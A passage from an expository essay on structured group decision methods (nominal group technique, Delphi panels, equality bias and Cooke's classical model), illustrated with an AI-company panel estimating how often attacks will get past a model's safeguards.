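Oversight wins by 14 points to 11. Suppose that just before the vote, somebody remarks that biology tests and cyber tests are both capability tests, and the facilitator combines them into one item. The five members who favoured a kind of test now put capability tests first and oversight second, and give their last point to incident reporting. Capability tests win by 15 points to 14, although nobody has changed their mind about any of the work. Whoever decides to merge items can therefore decide the winner without arguing for anything or talking for more than a few seconds.

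The merger may be fair, since five of the seven members put some kind of test first and the longer list split their support. But all five preferred oversight to one of the two kinds of test. The merged item may cost twice as much as either kind alone, and the vote doesn't show which kind to fund if the budget covers only one.

According to *The Nominal Group Technique*, the person who contributed an idea should decide whether it duplicates another, and the facilitator should watch for the group's urge to sort items into categories. McMillan and colleagues describe a looser version in which the group combines similar items if everyone agrees. Open agreement is weak protection when the senior member proposes the merger, so the panel could let any member block one in writing. It could also ask whether the company might sensibly fund one item without the other, in which case they are not duplicates.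 If members still dispute a merger, they can rank all five original items, which lets the organiser estimate the result with and without the merger.

Gekker and colleagues held a workshop where 14 experts brainstormed AI security projects, consolidated the list and removed duplicates, then scored each project's importance. This order is sensible because it avoids scoring the same project twice. To check such a result, readers need the list from before the merging as well as the scores.

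Software, rather than the senior member, could merge similar ideas. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) proposes that people first develop ideas privately with an AI model and submit them to an anonymous pool. Before discussion begins, the model removes clues to who wrote what and groups near-duplicates. The result would still depend on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates, and someone has to set that threshold.

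### Other openings for a dominant voice

The nominal group technique restrains participants and the facilitator during silent writing and voting, but they can still influence the group before and between those stages. *Identifying competencies required for medication prescribing for general practice residents*, a study that used the technique in medical training, therefore goes too far in describing its structure as ensuring that no participant dominates and that the facilitator has no influence.

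The wording of the question affects which ideas members can offer. "Which further tests should we run before release?" assumes both that the company will release the model and that the answer is a test, which leaves out ideas such as oversight or a delay. The University of Kentucky advises organisers to define the issue in general terms without offering solutions. "What could go wrong if we release this model, and what should we do about it?" is closer to that advice. Two people who disagree about the release could draft the question together and try it out on a few outsiders. Facilitators often show a sample answer to illustrate how much detail they want, and a sample from an unrelated subject is less likely to influence members' ideas.

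Background material can shape the answers too. Totikidis (2010) ran a session with seven residents of a Melbourne district, who rated ideas for improving local health with cards showing one to five stars. They had already spent three weekly sessions learning about health from the organiser. These sessions were a deliberate part of the programme and probably made the residents' ideas better informed, but they may also have influenced what the residents wrote during the silent stage. A company that sends its panel a briefing could let members with different views each contribute a page.

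Clarification is the easiest stage for a dominant member to exploit, because members can express opinions through questions. If the senior member asks, "Don't we already do enough on incident reporting?", everyone learns how that member will vote. The facilitator can ask members to save such remarks for after the ballot and give each item about the same amount of time, which is a little over a minute each for 25 items in half an hour. The panel could also hold a quick private ballot before clarification and another after it. A large change on one item would give the panel a reason to review how that item was discussed, but it would not prove that anyone was dominant, since the tester may have explained something important.

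The facilitator writes down the items, proposes mergers and may choose the order of business, so they can shape the result without stating a view, as an automated moderator can. An outsider with no stake in the result is a better facilitator than the manager whose budget is under discussion. *The Nominal Group Technique* also suggests having someone other than the recorder read the list back, which would expose an idea that changed when it was written on the flip chart.

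Groups can make some of these decisions themselves. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes an online platform on which participants propose questions for a panel of experts and rank them by importance. They edit the highest-ranked question first, because time may run out before they reach the others. Whoever sets up the session still chooses what kind of result the group will produce, but a moderator cannot eliminate a question by leaving it until last.

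Whoever chooses the panel can change which priority wins before the meeting begins. Without the two members who favour incident reporting, biology tests would have beaten oversight by 11 points to 10, even if everyone else had voted the same way. Publishing the selection criteria in advance helps, as does letting several people nominate members.

McMillan and colleagues note that organisers usually group people of similar status and hold separate meetings for the others, to avoid deference. This protects junior staff but may leave them without the people who have the authority to act on their ideas. One research team therefore had separate groups rank themes first, then brought people together in mixed groups to discuss the results and rank again. Using separate groups also lets organisers check whether their rankings agree. In a Tanzanian study that Totikidis describes, male and female groups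 from four villages all ranked malaria as the worst disease problem, although they differed on other problems.

### Objections to the technique

The technique leaves little room for debate. The tester may not have time to explain the flaw, and members from different fields might find a better idea by arguing than any of them wrote down alone. A planning manual from USAID, then the US foreign aid agency, lists such cross-fertilisation as an advantage of brainstorming, but warns that one or two members may dominate. The evidence suggests that people produce more ideas when they work separately. According to Stroebe and Diehl's review, even the best remedies for production blocking had only brought groups up to the level of the same people working alone.

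Diehl and Stroebe recommended generating ideas individually and then evaluating them together. The panel can debate the top three or four items from the first ballot and vote again. This gives dominant voices influence again, but the first ballot still records what people thought before the debate. If the panel may face a hidden profile, members can list facts as well as proposals in the silent stage.

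Another complaint is that the ballot records numbers without reasons. An executive who sees that oversight got 14 points can't tell whether the members had a good argument or a vague feeling. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* describes a way to get reasons while keeping judgments independent. Everyone turns over a voting card at the same moment, then explains their vote in turn. The paper argues that people who must vote before they know what others think, and then defend the vote aloud, find it hard to keep hiding behind someone else's explanation. The votes are no longer confidential, though, so a junior member may prefer to write a sentence of explanation on an unsigned ballot.

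The result also depends on the scoring rule. If a first choice were worth 4 points instead of 3, oversight and biology tests would tie at 14. If it were worth 5, biology tests would win by 17 to 14. If only first choices counted, oversight would get nothing, because it is everybody's second choice. Members can also exploit the rule. If two of the three members who ranked biology tests first gave their 2 points to the security of model weights instead of oversight, biology tests would win by 11 to 10, and a private ballot would hide what they had done.

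The panel can at least choose the rule before anyone sees the list, so that nobody can pick one to suit a favourite. It can also publish all seven rankings without names, although in such a small group people may guess who cast which. The rankings would show that oversight has broad support but no enthusiasts, which is more useful to the company than just knowing which item won. The panel may not need a vote at all. Taylor-Powell (2002), in *Collecting Group Data*, notes that generating ideas is valuable by itself, and a company that only wants to know what it has overlooked can stop after clarification and keep the whole list.

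## Anonymity and the Delphi method

The nominal group technique hides how people voted, but everyone in the room sees who proposed each idea. The Delphi method hides names throughout. Panellists answer a series of questionnaires, usually without meeting, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of one another's answers and reasons. Saeri and colleagues used a version of it to collect their 272 experts' views on AI risks.

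### How a Delphi exercise runs

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts the original experiment, in which four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer estimated how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several more questionnaires, the range was 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the panel had moved closer to the truth.

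Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires. The panel of seven could use it to estimate the share of attacks that will get past the safeguards:

1. The organisers ask an open question, such as what might cause the safeguards to fail. They turn the answers into a structured questionnaire.
2. Each member privately estimates the share of attacks that will succeed. The answers are again 10, 20, 20, 25, 35, 45 and 55%.
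3. The organisers send everyone the median, 25, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Here they are 20 and 45, the middle values of the three lowest and the three highest answers. Members answer again, and anyone still outside the quartiles must explain why.
4. The organisers circulate these reasons without names, along with the new median and quartiles. Members may change their answers one last time, and the median of these answers is the panel's estimate.

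Organisers often skip the first step and write all the questions themselves to save time, which gives them the same power over the agenda as a facilitator who words the question in the nominal group technique.

The number of rounds can also vary. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, advise stopping when the answers are stable, even if people still disagree, and say that three structured rounds are generally enough. The evidence for three rounds is thin. In one experiment, estimates became more accurate up to the third round and then got worse, while in another their quality rose up to the fourth. Members also tend to drop out after each round, so continuing until people agree may leave the organisers with fewer opinions to summarise.

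### The four features

Rowe and Wright define the method by four features: anonymity, repetition, controlled feedback and a statistical summary. Each is meant to solve a different problem.

| Feature | What it means for the panel | Problem it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody knows who answered 10 or 55 | Deference to a dominant member |
| Repetition | Everyone can answer again | Defending an old answer to save face |
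| Controlled feedback | Organisers return a summary of answers and reasons | Irrelevant or self-interested talk |
| Statistical summary | The median is the result, so nobody has to agree | Pressure to conform |

An ordinary meeting may lack all four features, and its members talk instead of writing. If a Delphi panel does better than a meeting, any of these differences could be the reason. Even a plain median of private estimates, with no second round, will often beat a discussion. It is therefore a mistake to credit anonymity with the whole improvement, though an easy one because anonymity is the method's best-known feature.

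### Anonymous to whom?

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes a method in which the organisers report opinions to the group without attributing them to individuals. Because panellists are anonymous to one another, a senior member's name cannot add weight to an estimate, and a junior member can disagree without the others knowing who disagreed.

Shang (2023) points out in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* that the organisers usually know who wrote what. They need names to send reminders and check qualifications. But if the organiser is the manager who decides promotions, a junior member may still write what that manager wants to read. An outside organiser, or software that removes names before anyone in the company sees the answers, would offer better protection.

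Panellists' anonymity to the public is a separate choice from their anonymity to each other. A company could publish panellists' names without linking them to their answers, or hide each person's answers from colleagues during the exercise and publish the final ones afterwards. The FDA's advisory committees do something close to the latter when members vote simultaneously and the committee then reveals how each of them voted.

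None of these is the same as independence, as the table shows.

| | Colleagues can't see who answered | People answer before hearing colleagues' views |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | No | No |
| Sealed estimates, then read out with names | No | Yes |
| First Delphi estimates | Yes | Yes |
| Later Delphi estimates | Yes | No |

Answers in later Delphi rounds are anonymous, but everyone has seen the same summary of earlier answers, so their errors may be more strongly correlated than in the first round. An executive should ask for the first-round estimates as well as the final ones.

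Hiding names may also fail to keep a small panel anonymous. If only one person has tested the safeguards, a comment that begins "When I tested the filter" has an obvious author. Organisers can remove such clues, but doing so may remove the best evidence for the comment.

### Delphi panels and ordinary meetings

Dalkey compared the Delphi method with discussion in an experiment with ten graduate students who were working at RAND for the summer. Two groups of five each answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. The questionnaire answers were more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and the discussion answers on 7. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that wide would arise about a quarter of the time. The discussions were better organised than most meetings, because the groups had to choose a leader at random, list what they knew and try several ways of reaching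 an answer.

In a second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. After the feedback, the median of all 23 answers was closer to the truth on 8 questions and further from it on 4. After the discussion, it improved on 9 and got worse on 8. Discussion seems to have added little once people had seen the summary, although 20 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

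Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on 2. Afterwards, the groups met to discuss a few of the forecasts. The Delphi groups' answers got worse in 7 of 9 cases, but the other groups' answers improved in 6 of 9. Perhaps the Delphi groups had already used most of what their members knew, so the meetings mainly exposed them to social pressure.

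Rowe and Wright reviewed the studies that followed. Delphi groups did better than traditional groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties and one study whose result depended on the task. Delphi groups also did better than plain averages of separate estimates in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties.

These scores are less decisive than they look. If Delphi and ordinary meetings were equally good, a score at least as lopsided as 5–1 would come up about 22% of the time. A score at least as lopsided as 12–2 would come up only about 1% of the time, but seven of the twelve favourable studies offered only qualified support, such as a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Many of those studies also compared a panel's first answers with its last. Both sets of answers are anonymous, so the comparison measures the benefit of feedback and repetition, not of anonymity.

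In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) removed two studies from the first score because those studies had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. That left Delphi ahead by three studies to one, with two ties. A 1974 study by Van de Ven and Delbecq, which Rowe and Wright had included in their count, asked groups to generate ideas. Its participants were most satisfied with the nominal group technique and about equally satisfied with Delphi and ordinary meetings.

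In a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues, Delphi groups' final estimates were less accurate than their initial ones on seven of eight questions. Ordinary groups did slightly better than the Delphi groups, and groups that wrote down estimates, talked and then wrote new ones did better than both. This "estimate-talk-estimate" procedure is a version of the nominal group technique for numerical questions, and participants know who is arguing for what. If hiding names were the main source of accuracy, this procedure should have done worse than Delphi.

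Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison with 227 students in 44 groups, most with four to six members. The groups estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000. A quarter of the groups used prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out according to the correct answer.

| Format | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
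| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The Delphi groups' error was about 22% smaller than the ordinary meetings' error, but the differences among the four formats were not statistically significant. With only 11 groups per format, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of this size. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two of the ten questions and significantly less accurate on none.

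The students in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment had no boss in the room and answered questions that didn't require specialist knowledge, so they had little need for anonymity. The researchers expected ordinary meetings to do worse in organisations with a hierarchy. That is plausible, given how people defer to senior colleagues, but the experiment did not test it.

The students rated the estimate-talk-estimate format best on most measures. Delphi groups reported the most disagreement, but they were also the most confident in their answers and felt freer to participate than people in ordinary meetings, who were the least confident. A panel that wants its members to accept the result might therefore use Delphi to collect estimates and then hold a meeting to explain them, though people who dislike writing comments to strangers may prefer to talk from the start.

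A Delphi exercise can be quick. Graefe and Armstrong's groups completed theirs in one-hour sessions with free software, though Shang reports that a two-round exercise can take two to six months. An AI company could run several rounds in a day if its reviewers had already read the test results.

### Hiding names and changing nothing else

To measure the effect of anonymity, researchers would have to run two Delphi panels that differ only in whether the summaries include names. Rowe and Wright noted that few studies had deliberately varied how a Delphi exercise was run. Evidence on anonymity alone comes mainly from other kinds of groups.

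In 2000 Postmes and Lea pooled 12 studies of groups using meeting software, some anonymously and some not. The only reliable effect of anonymity was that people contributed more, especially more criticism. That is useful for a panel in which somebody is afraid to mention a flaw, but it doesn't show that the panel will reach a better decision, since criticism can be wrong and people can ignore it.

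Experiments on peer review isolate the effect of a name more cleanly. Huber and colleagues (2022) asked more than 500 researchers to review the same economics paper, which a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's name.

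The experiment doesn't show which verdict was right. A Nobel prize is some evidence that a person's work is good, and reviewers may reasonably give a laureate's unclear passage the benefit of the doubt. But the reviewers could read the whole paper and judge the argument for themselves. On an AI safety panel, a famous researcher's name could have a similar effect on a comment that everyone can check.

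Anonymity can't eliminate conformity. In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment, in which a majority gives plainly wrong answers, but had some participants sit in separate cubicles and answer by pressing a button. These participants conformed less than people who answered face to face, but many still went along with the majority on some questions. Fear of embarrassment can't be the whole explanation, because people also treat a majority's view as evidence, and a Delphi summary shows them what the majority thinks.

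### Why panellists change their answers

Dalkey found that an answer's distance from the median best predicted whether people would change it. Answers far from the truth also moved more, but what Dalkey called the "pull of the true" was much weaker than the "pull of the median".

This makes it harder than it seems for a second round to improve the result. Suppose each member of the panel of seven moves halfway towards the median of 25:

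| | Lowest | | | Median | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| Second answer | 17.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

The range is now half as wide, but the median is still 25, which is 15 points below the true figure of 40. The mean has moved from 30 to 27.5, further from the truth. The median doesn't change unless at least one person crosses it, however many people move closer to it.

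In Dalkey's experiments the median nevertheless tended to improve. After feedback it moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so about 64% of the changes were improvements. This was partly because people who kept their answers tended to have been more accurate to begin with. When the others moved towards the group, the group's average moved towards the people who had kept their answers. Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a similar pattern when people exchanged numerical estimates in networks where everyone was equally connected.

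Accuracy improved much less than agreement did. Dalkey found that for a given spread of answers, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first, and concluded that people had converged too much. One remedy he proposed was to tell people only what percentage of the panel had answered lower than they did, so that they would have no exact number to copy. The member at 55 would learn that everyone else was lower, but not that the median was 25.

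Answering twice is not enough by itself. In two of Dalkey's experiments, people reconsidered 20 questions without seeing feedback. The median improved on 9 questions and got worse on 9 in one experiment, and improved on 4 and got worse on 7 in the other. Later studies, however, found that feedback was no better than simply answering again, and sometimes worse. Rowe and Wright suspect that those studies gave people too little information, often just a mean or median.

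Sharing people's reasons may help a group more than sharing statistics about its answers. In an experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996, people answered again after seeing statistics about the group's forecasts, other people's reasons without any averages, or nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, they tended to become more accurate. The others made bigger changes that did not tend to help. Dalkey had earlier found no benefit from collecting and circulating reasons, but those reasons came only from people with outlying answers to almanac questions, such as the number of telephones in Africa, and these people may have had little to offer beyond a guess.

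It is unclear whether confident people change their answers less. Scheibe and colleagues found in 1975 that they do, but Rowe and Wright did not find this. If confident people do hold firm while others move, the panel will drift towards them whether or not they are right. A stubborn member can therefore dominate even an anonymous panel, as in DeGroot's model.

People sometimes change their answers because they have considered someone else's needs. In *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change*, patients and health professionals rated how important it was to measure various outcomes in cancer trials, and explained any large changes in their scores. As the title indicates, a major reason was that they had put themselves in other people's position. This kind of revision makes sense when a panel is deciding what matters. An engineer who has never considered how fraud affects its victims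 might rank it higher after reading a comment about those effects.

Members of a Delphi panel can have good reason to move towards the majority. Suppose seven members know equally little and made their estimates separately. Each should then give every other estimate as much weight as their own, which means moving all the way to the mean. Revision becomes conformity when people move further than the evidence justifies. A member who has already taken the others' first estimates into account learns nothing new in the next round if the others have only moved closer together. Yet the narrower range looks more convincing, and a member whose estimate is still far from the others' may feel foolish.

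Organisers can ask everyone who changes an answer to say why, to check whether they are simply deferring to the group. "I hadn't considered split requests" points to new information, while "I was too far from the others" doesn't, although the person may still be right to move. Members of an anonymous panel can defer to the median much as members of an ordinary panel defer to a senior colleague, so summaries might work better if they gave the reasons before the numbers.

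### One tester among seven unnamed panellists

The hardest case for anonymity is a panel in which one person knows much more than the others. In Dalkey's example, that person's answer might be better than any other member's but still worse than the answer the group could reach by pooling everything its members knew. An anonymous panel may not learn which answer came from the most knowledgeable member.

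Suppose the member who estimated 45 is the one who tested the safeguards. If the panel exchanges only numbers, that estimate is one of seven and the median is 25. The median would still be 25 if the tester changed the estimate to 95. Using the median stops a dominant member from dragging the result upwards, but it also stops the only person with direct evidence from raising it.

The rule about who gives reasons makes this worse. The tester's estimate of 45 is at the upper quartile, not above it, so the organisers would ask only the members at 10 and 55 for their reasons and might never hear about the flaw. Collecting reasons from everybody would be essential here. Rowe and Wright recommend it, partly because people with similar estimates can have different reasons for them.

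The tester then describes the flaw with split requests and attaches the test log, which the other members can check without knowing the tester's name. If they each move halfway from their own estimate to 45, the median rises to 35 and the mean to 37.5, both much closer to 40. Anonymity has not hurt the panel's judgment, and it may have helped if the tester was afraid to contradict the senior member.

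The result is different if the tester can't explain the judgment. Experienced people often notice patterns they find hard to put into words. If the tester writes only "I think these filters are weaker than they look" and the comment is signed, the others might give that view half the weight, which would bring the panel to 36.3. Without the name, the comment could have come from anyone, so the others would have little reason to change their estimates.

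Showing names can also give the wrong person more influence. If the panel instead gives half the weight to the senior member, whose estimate was 20, the result is 25.8. Showing names improves the estimate only if members know whose experience is relevant to the question and don't give more weight to rank.

Organisers could label a comment with relevant experience, such as "has tested this system", instead of a name. In a panel of seven this would probably identify the tester, but it would still hide the senior member's rank. It would be fairer to ask the tester first, because someone who fears the consequences may prefer to remain unknown. If the organisers measure everyone's accuracy on test questions, they can give more weight to the more accurate members' answers without revealing any names.

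A sensible compromise is to keep the first two rounds anonymous, then let anyone who wishes reveal their identity and explain their experience before a final private estimate. If the organisers keep the figures from every round, they can see whether the panel's estimates changed when it learned about the flaw or only when it learned who had reported it. A change that came only after the tester was identified might be justified, but it would give the executive a good reason to ask the tester some questions.

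### Accountability, interests and the organisers

People may take less care over an answer when they know nobody can trace it to them. Dalkey considered it an advantage that anonymity spreads responsibility and frees people from inhibitions, but some inhibitions are useful, such as an expert's reluctance to declare a dangerous model safe after only skimming the report.

Panellists could explain their answers to an outside organiser who keeps their names from the rest of the panel. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they know in advance that they will have to justify their judgments to an audience whose views they don't know. When they know the audience's views, they tend to shift towards them. An organiser who has not taken a position is therefore a better audience than the senior member.

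Anonymity can also hide conflicts of interest. Suppose the members who estimated 10, 20 and 20 all own shares in the company. Their colleagues would want to know this before being reassured by their low estimates. The organisers can collect declarations of interest privately and report results separately for members with and without shares. In this example, the median is 25 for all seven members but 40 for the four without shares. Publishing both figures would reveal the gap without naming anybody, at least if the company doesn't publish who owns its shares. The gap would not prove that the shareholders were biased, since they may know the safeguards better than outsiders do.

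The organisers have a great deal of influence because they choose the panel, word the questions, and decide which reasons to circulate and when to stop. In a 1971 study of goals for a school of education, Cyphert and Gant falsified the feedback on one unpopular goal so that it appeared to have strong support. Participants then rated it well above average. An organiser with an interest in the outcome could have a similar effect without lying, by summarising one side's reasons more persuasively.

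In an ordinary meeting, a member who hears the chair misstate their argument can object immediately. Delphi panels can get some of this protection if the organisers circulate comments word for word, or ask each author to approve the summary of their reasons before it goes out. Having two people write separate summaries would also help, but would take more time.

Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, RAND's evaluation of its own method, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and had no scientific validation. He recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments. The later comparisons with meetings and averages weaken his verdict on accuracy but don't settle it. Rowe and Wright observe that many of the experiments used students, almanac questions and little feedback, and they argue that such simplified versions represent the method poorly. These versions could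 understate what Delphi can do with real experts. The experiments could also understate what a good meeting can do, because colleagues who care about the result may know whom to trust.

Agreement can be misleading even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose 12 of 20 panellists vote that a safeguard is adequate. That is 60%, short of a 75% threshold for consensus. Five of the eight who voted no then drop out, perhaps because they are tired of being in the minority. With 12 of the remaining 15 in favour, agreement rises to 80%, and the organisers can announce a consensus although nobody has changed their mind. Shang reports that dropout rates in Delphi studies range from 0 to 92%, and warns that departing dissenters can create a false consensus. Organisers should therefore report how the people who left had voted.

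Some panels may do better not to seek agreement. A "policy Delphi" uses similar rounds to bring out disagreements and the reasons behind them. This would suit a panel asking whether election manipulation is a worse risk than biological weapons, because pushing its members towards one median would hide whether they disagreed about facts or values.

### Reporting rules and AI assistance

Readers can judge these choices only if organisers describe them. In 2024, Gattrell and colleagues published ACCORD, a 35-item checklist for reporting consensus exercises in health research. It includes how organisers chose the panel, how they defined consensus, what feedback members received and who paid for the work. An AI company could adopt most of it unchanged. Reporting these details can expose a badly run exercise, but it doesn't make a panel accurate or unbiased.

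The most useful additions to a Delphi panel's report on AI risk would be the estimates from every round, the number of people who left after each round, and a list of who could see participants' names. Readers could then check whether the panel converged because of new reasons or because dissenters gave up.

AI could reduce the work of running a panel. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to review the literature and answer the panel's questions alongside human experts. In one test, the model used only public sources that predated each of six published expert statements, and its answers matched their conclusions on 95% of items. In another, six clinicians rated 20 statements about insomnia, and the model's answers matched the direction of their views 95% of the time.

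Speed and Metwally limited the sources that Gemini could consult, but part of this agreement could still come from published conclusions it saw in training. Agreement with experts also shows only that the model can reproduce their opinion. If the experts share a mistake, a model trained on the same literature is likely to make it too.

They also tried the approach on training plans for runners and for people who lift weights. Each panel had six senior experts, who rated 143 items in one case and 159 in the other and explained their ratings. The experts reached some form of consensus on over 90% of the items. But each exercise had only one round, so the experts could not revise their ratings after seeing one another's answers. By the usual definition, this is closer to a structured survey than to a Delphi exercise.

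The arrangement also gave one person, the facilitator, a lot of power. The facilitator chose the model's sources, sorted the experts' explanations into categories and decided whether experts who seemed to disagree were only assuming different conditions. This distinction is useful, because "safe if attackers have no more than ten attempts" and "unsafe if they have a thousand" are compatible. But a facilitator who wants agreement can often find a condition that seems to reconcile two people who really disagree.

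A company that uses AI this way could have a second person sort the explanations without seeing the first person's decisions, and let the panellists object to how their views were classified. Panellists should also write their first estimates before reading anything the AI has prepared, so that they don't all start from its mistakes.

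## Equal say or weighted say

Silent writing, private ballots and anonymous medians all move a group towards equal say, which protects it from a dominant voice but loses knowledge if one member knows more. Suppose six members of the panel have a typical error of 20 points on the attack estimate and the tester has a typical error of 5, with nobody biased and all errors unrelated. The plain mean of the seven estimates would typically miss by 7 points, so the panel would do better to adopt the tester's figure. Giving the tester 73% of the say and splitting the rest equally among the other six would cut the typical error to 4.3 points.

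A panel can act on this objection only if it can tell who knows more, and people find that surprisingly hard.

### Equality bias

People who work together as equals tend to give a weaker partner too much say. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) studied this in Denmark, Iran and China. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), 98 men worked in pairs on 256 rounds of a visual task. Each man privately judged which of two brief displays contained a faint target and rated his confidence. When the two disagreed, one of them, picked at random, decided for the pair.

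The better partner was right in about 70% of the disagreements but gave way in more than 40% of them. The weaker partner gave way in only about half. This pattern continued when the researchers showed both men their running scores, paid them for correct joint answers, or secretly made the task harder for the weaker one.

The press release treats 30% as the right rate for the better partner to give way. That makes sense only if he can tell when he is wrong, for instance from how confident each man feels. If he can't, he should never give way. He would be right in 70% of disagreements if he always kept his own answer, but in only 54% if he gave way at random in 40% of them.

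*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes earlier experiments by Bahrami and others in which pairs of similar ability did better than their better member, but very unequal pairs did not. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* puts the dividing line where the weaker partner has about 0.4 of the stronger one's sensitivity (ability to detect the target). A simple model explains this figure. If the partners only compare how confident they feel, a pair with sensitivities S₁ and S₂ has a joint sensitivity of (S₁ + S₂)/√2, which beats the stronger partner only when the weaker has at least 0.41 of the stronger's sensitivity. If they could also share how reliable their confidence is, their joint sensitivity would be √(S₁² + S₂²), which is never worse than the stronger partner's alone. In a panel, "I'm fairly sure" is therefore much more useful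 when the speaker adds evidence that their confidence is reliable, such as "I've tested six systems like this one".

Bahrami suggests that people may give each other equal say to share the blame or to avoid excluding a partner. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups match one another's outward confidence, which hides differences in ability.

Equality bias looks like the opposite of dominance, but in both cases people's influence doesn't match their knowledge. Unlike office colleagues, the people in these pairs had no ranks to guide them, so the experiments can't show which mistake is more common in a panel with a senior member. They also tested only pairs of men, on a task that requires no expertise. People sometimes do better when they aren't fully independent. Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues, in *Social influence protects collective decision making from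 equality bias*, found that seeing a partner's choice before deciding can protect pairs from the bias, perhaps because an unsure person then follows a more confident one.

### Status as a guide to accuracy

Panels usually identify their experts by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this practice in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, saw and discussed one another's answers, and answered again.

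People agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with colleagues' ratings, and people with more years of experience tended to get higher ratings in every workshop (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84). But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with the size of people's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. A negative correlation means that higher-rated people came closer to the truth.

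Workshops of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect a weak link, however. Pooling all six workshops gives a correlation of about −0.19 in both rounds (P of about 0.06). Reputation therefore probably helps predict accuracy, but a correlation of that size would account for only about 4% of the differences in accuracy. The small number of questions also makes each person's accuracy score noisy, which would make any true link look weaker.

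The groups' average second answers did about as well as the best-regarded person or better, except in one workshop where that person was slightly ahead. Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them. Confidence is not a substitute for testing, since *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average.

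### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to turn test results into influence is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology and two colleagues proposed in 1988. It works like this:

1. The organisers write test questions from the experts' field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Ten questions is typical.
2. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one.
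3. The organisers give each expert a calibration score, which measures whether the truth fell inside and outside these values as often as it should.
4. They also give each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The group's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

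The three values divide the scale into four bands, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5% of the time. Call these shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares an expert actually achieved s₁ to s₄. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the mismatch over N questions:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

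The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least that large by chance. Suppose the tester answers ten questions and the truth falls in the four bands 1, 3, 4 and 2 times. T is then 3.56, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse 31% of the time.

For the information score, let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of the whole scale that the four bands cover. The score for one question is p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄), and the organisers average it over the test questions. In this example three panel members take the test. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the scale runs from 0 to 100 and that their ranges on the test questions cover the same parts of the scale as their ranges for the attack estimate.

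| | Tester | Senior member | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, middle and high values for the attack estimate | 30, 45, 65 | 15, 20, 25 | 5, 35, 75 |
| Test answers in each band | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5, 0 |
| Calibration score | 0.314 | 0.0018 | 0.683 |
| Information score | 0.672 | 1.787 | 0.155 |
| Product | 0.211 | 0.003 | 0.106 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 67% | 0% | 33% |

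The senior member's narrow ranges had the highest information score, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. The generalist was the best calibrated, but gave ranges too wide to be of much use. The weighted distribution has a median of about 43, compared with about 32 if the three people are weighted equally. The true figure is 40, so the weighted median is closer, but an invented example can't show that the method usually works.

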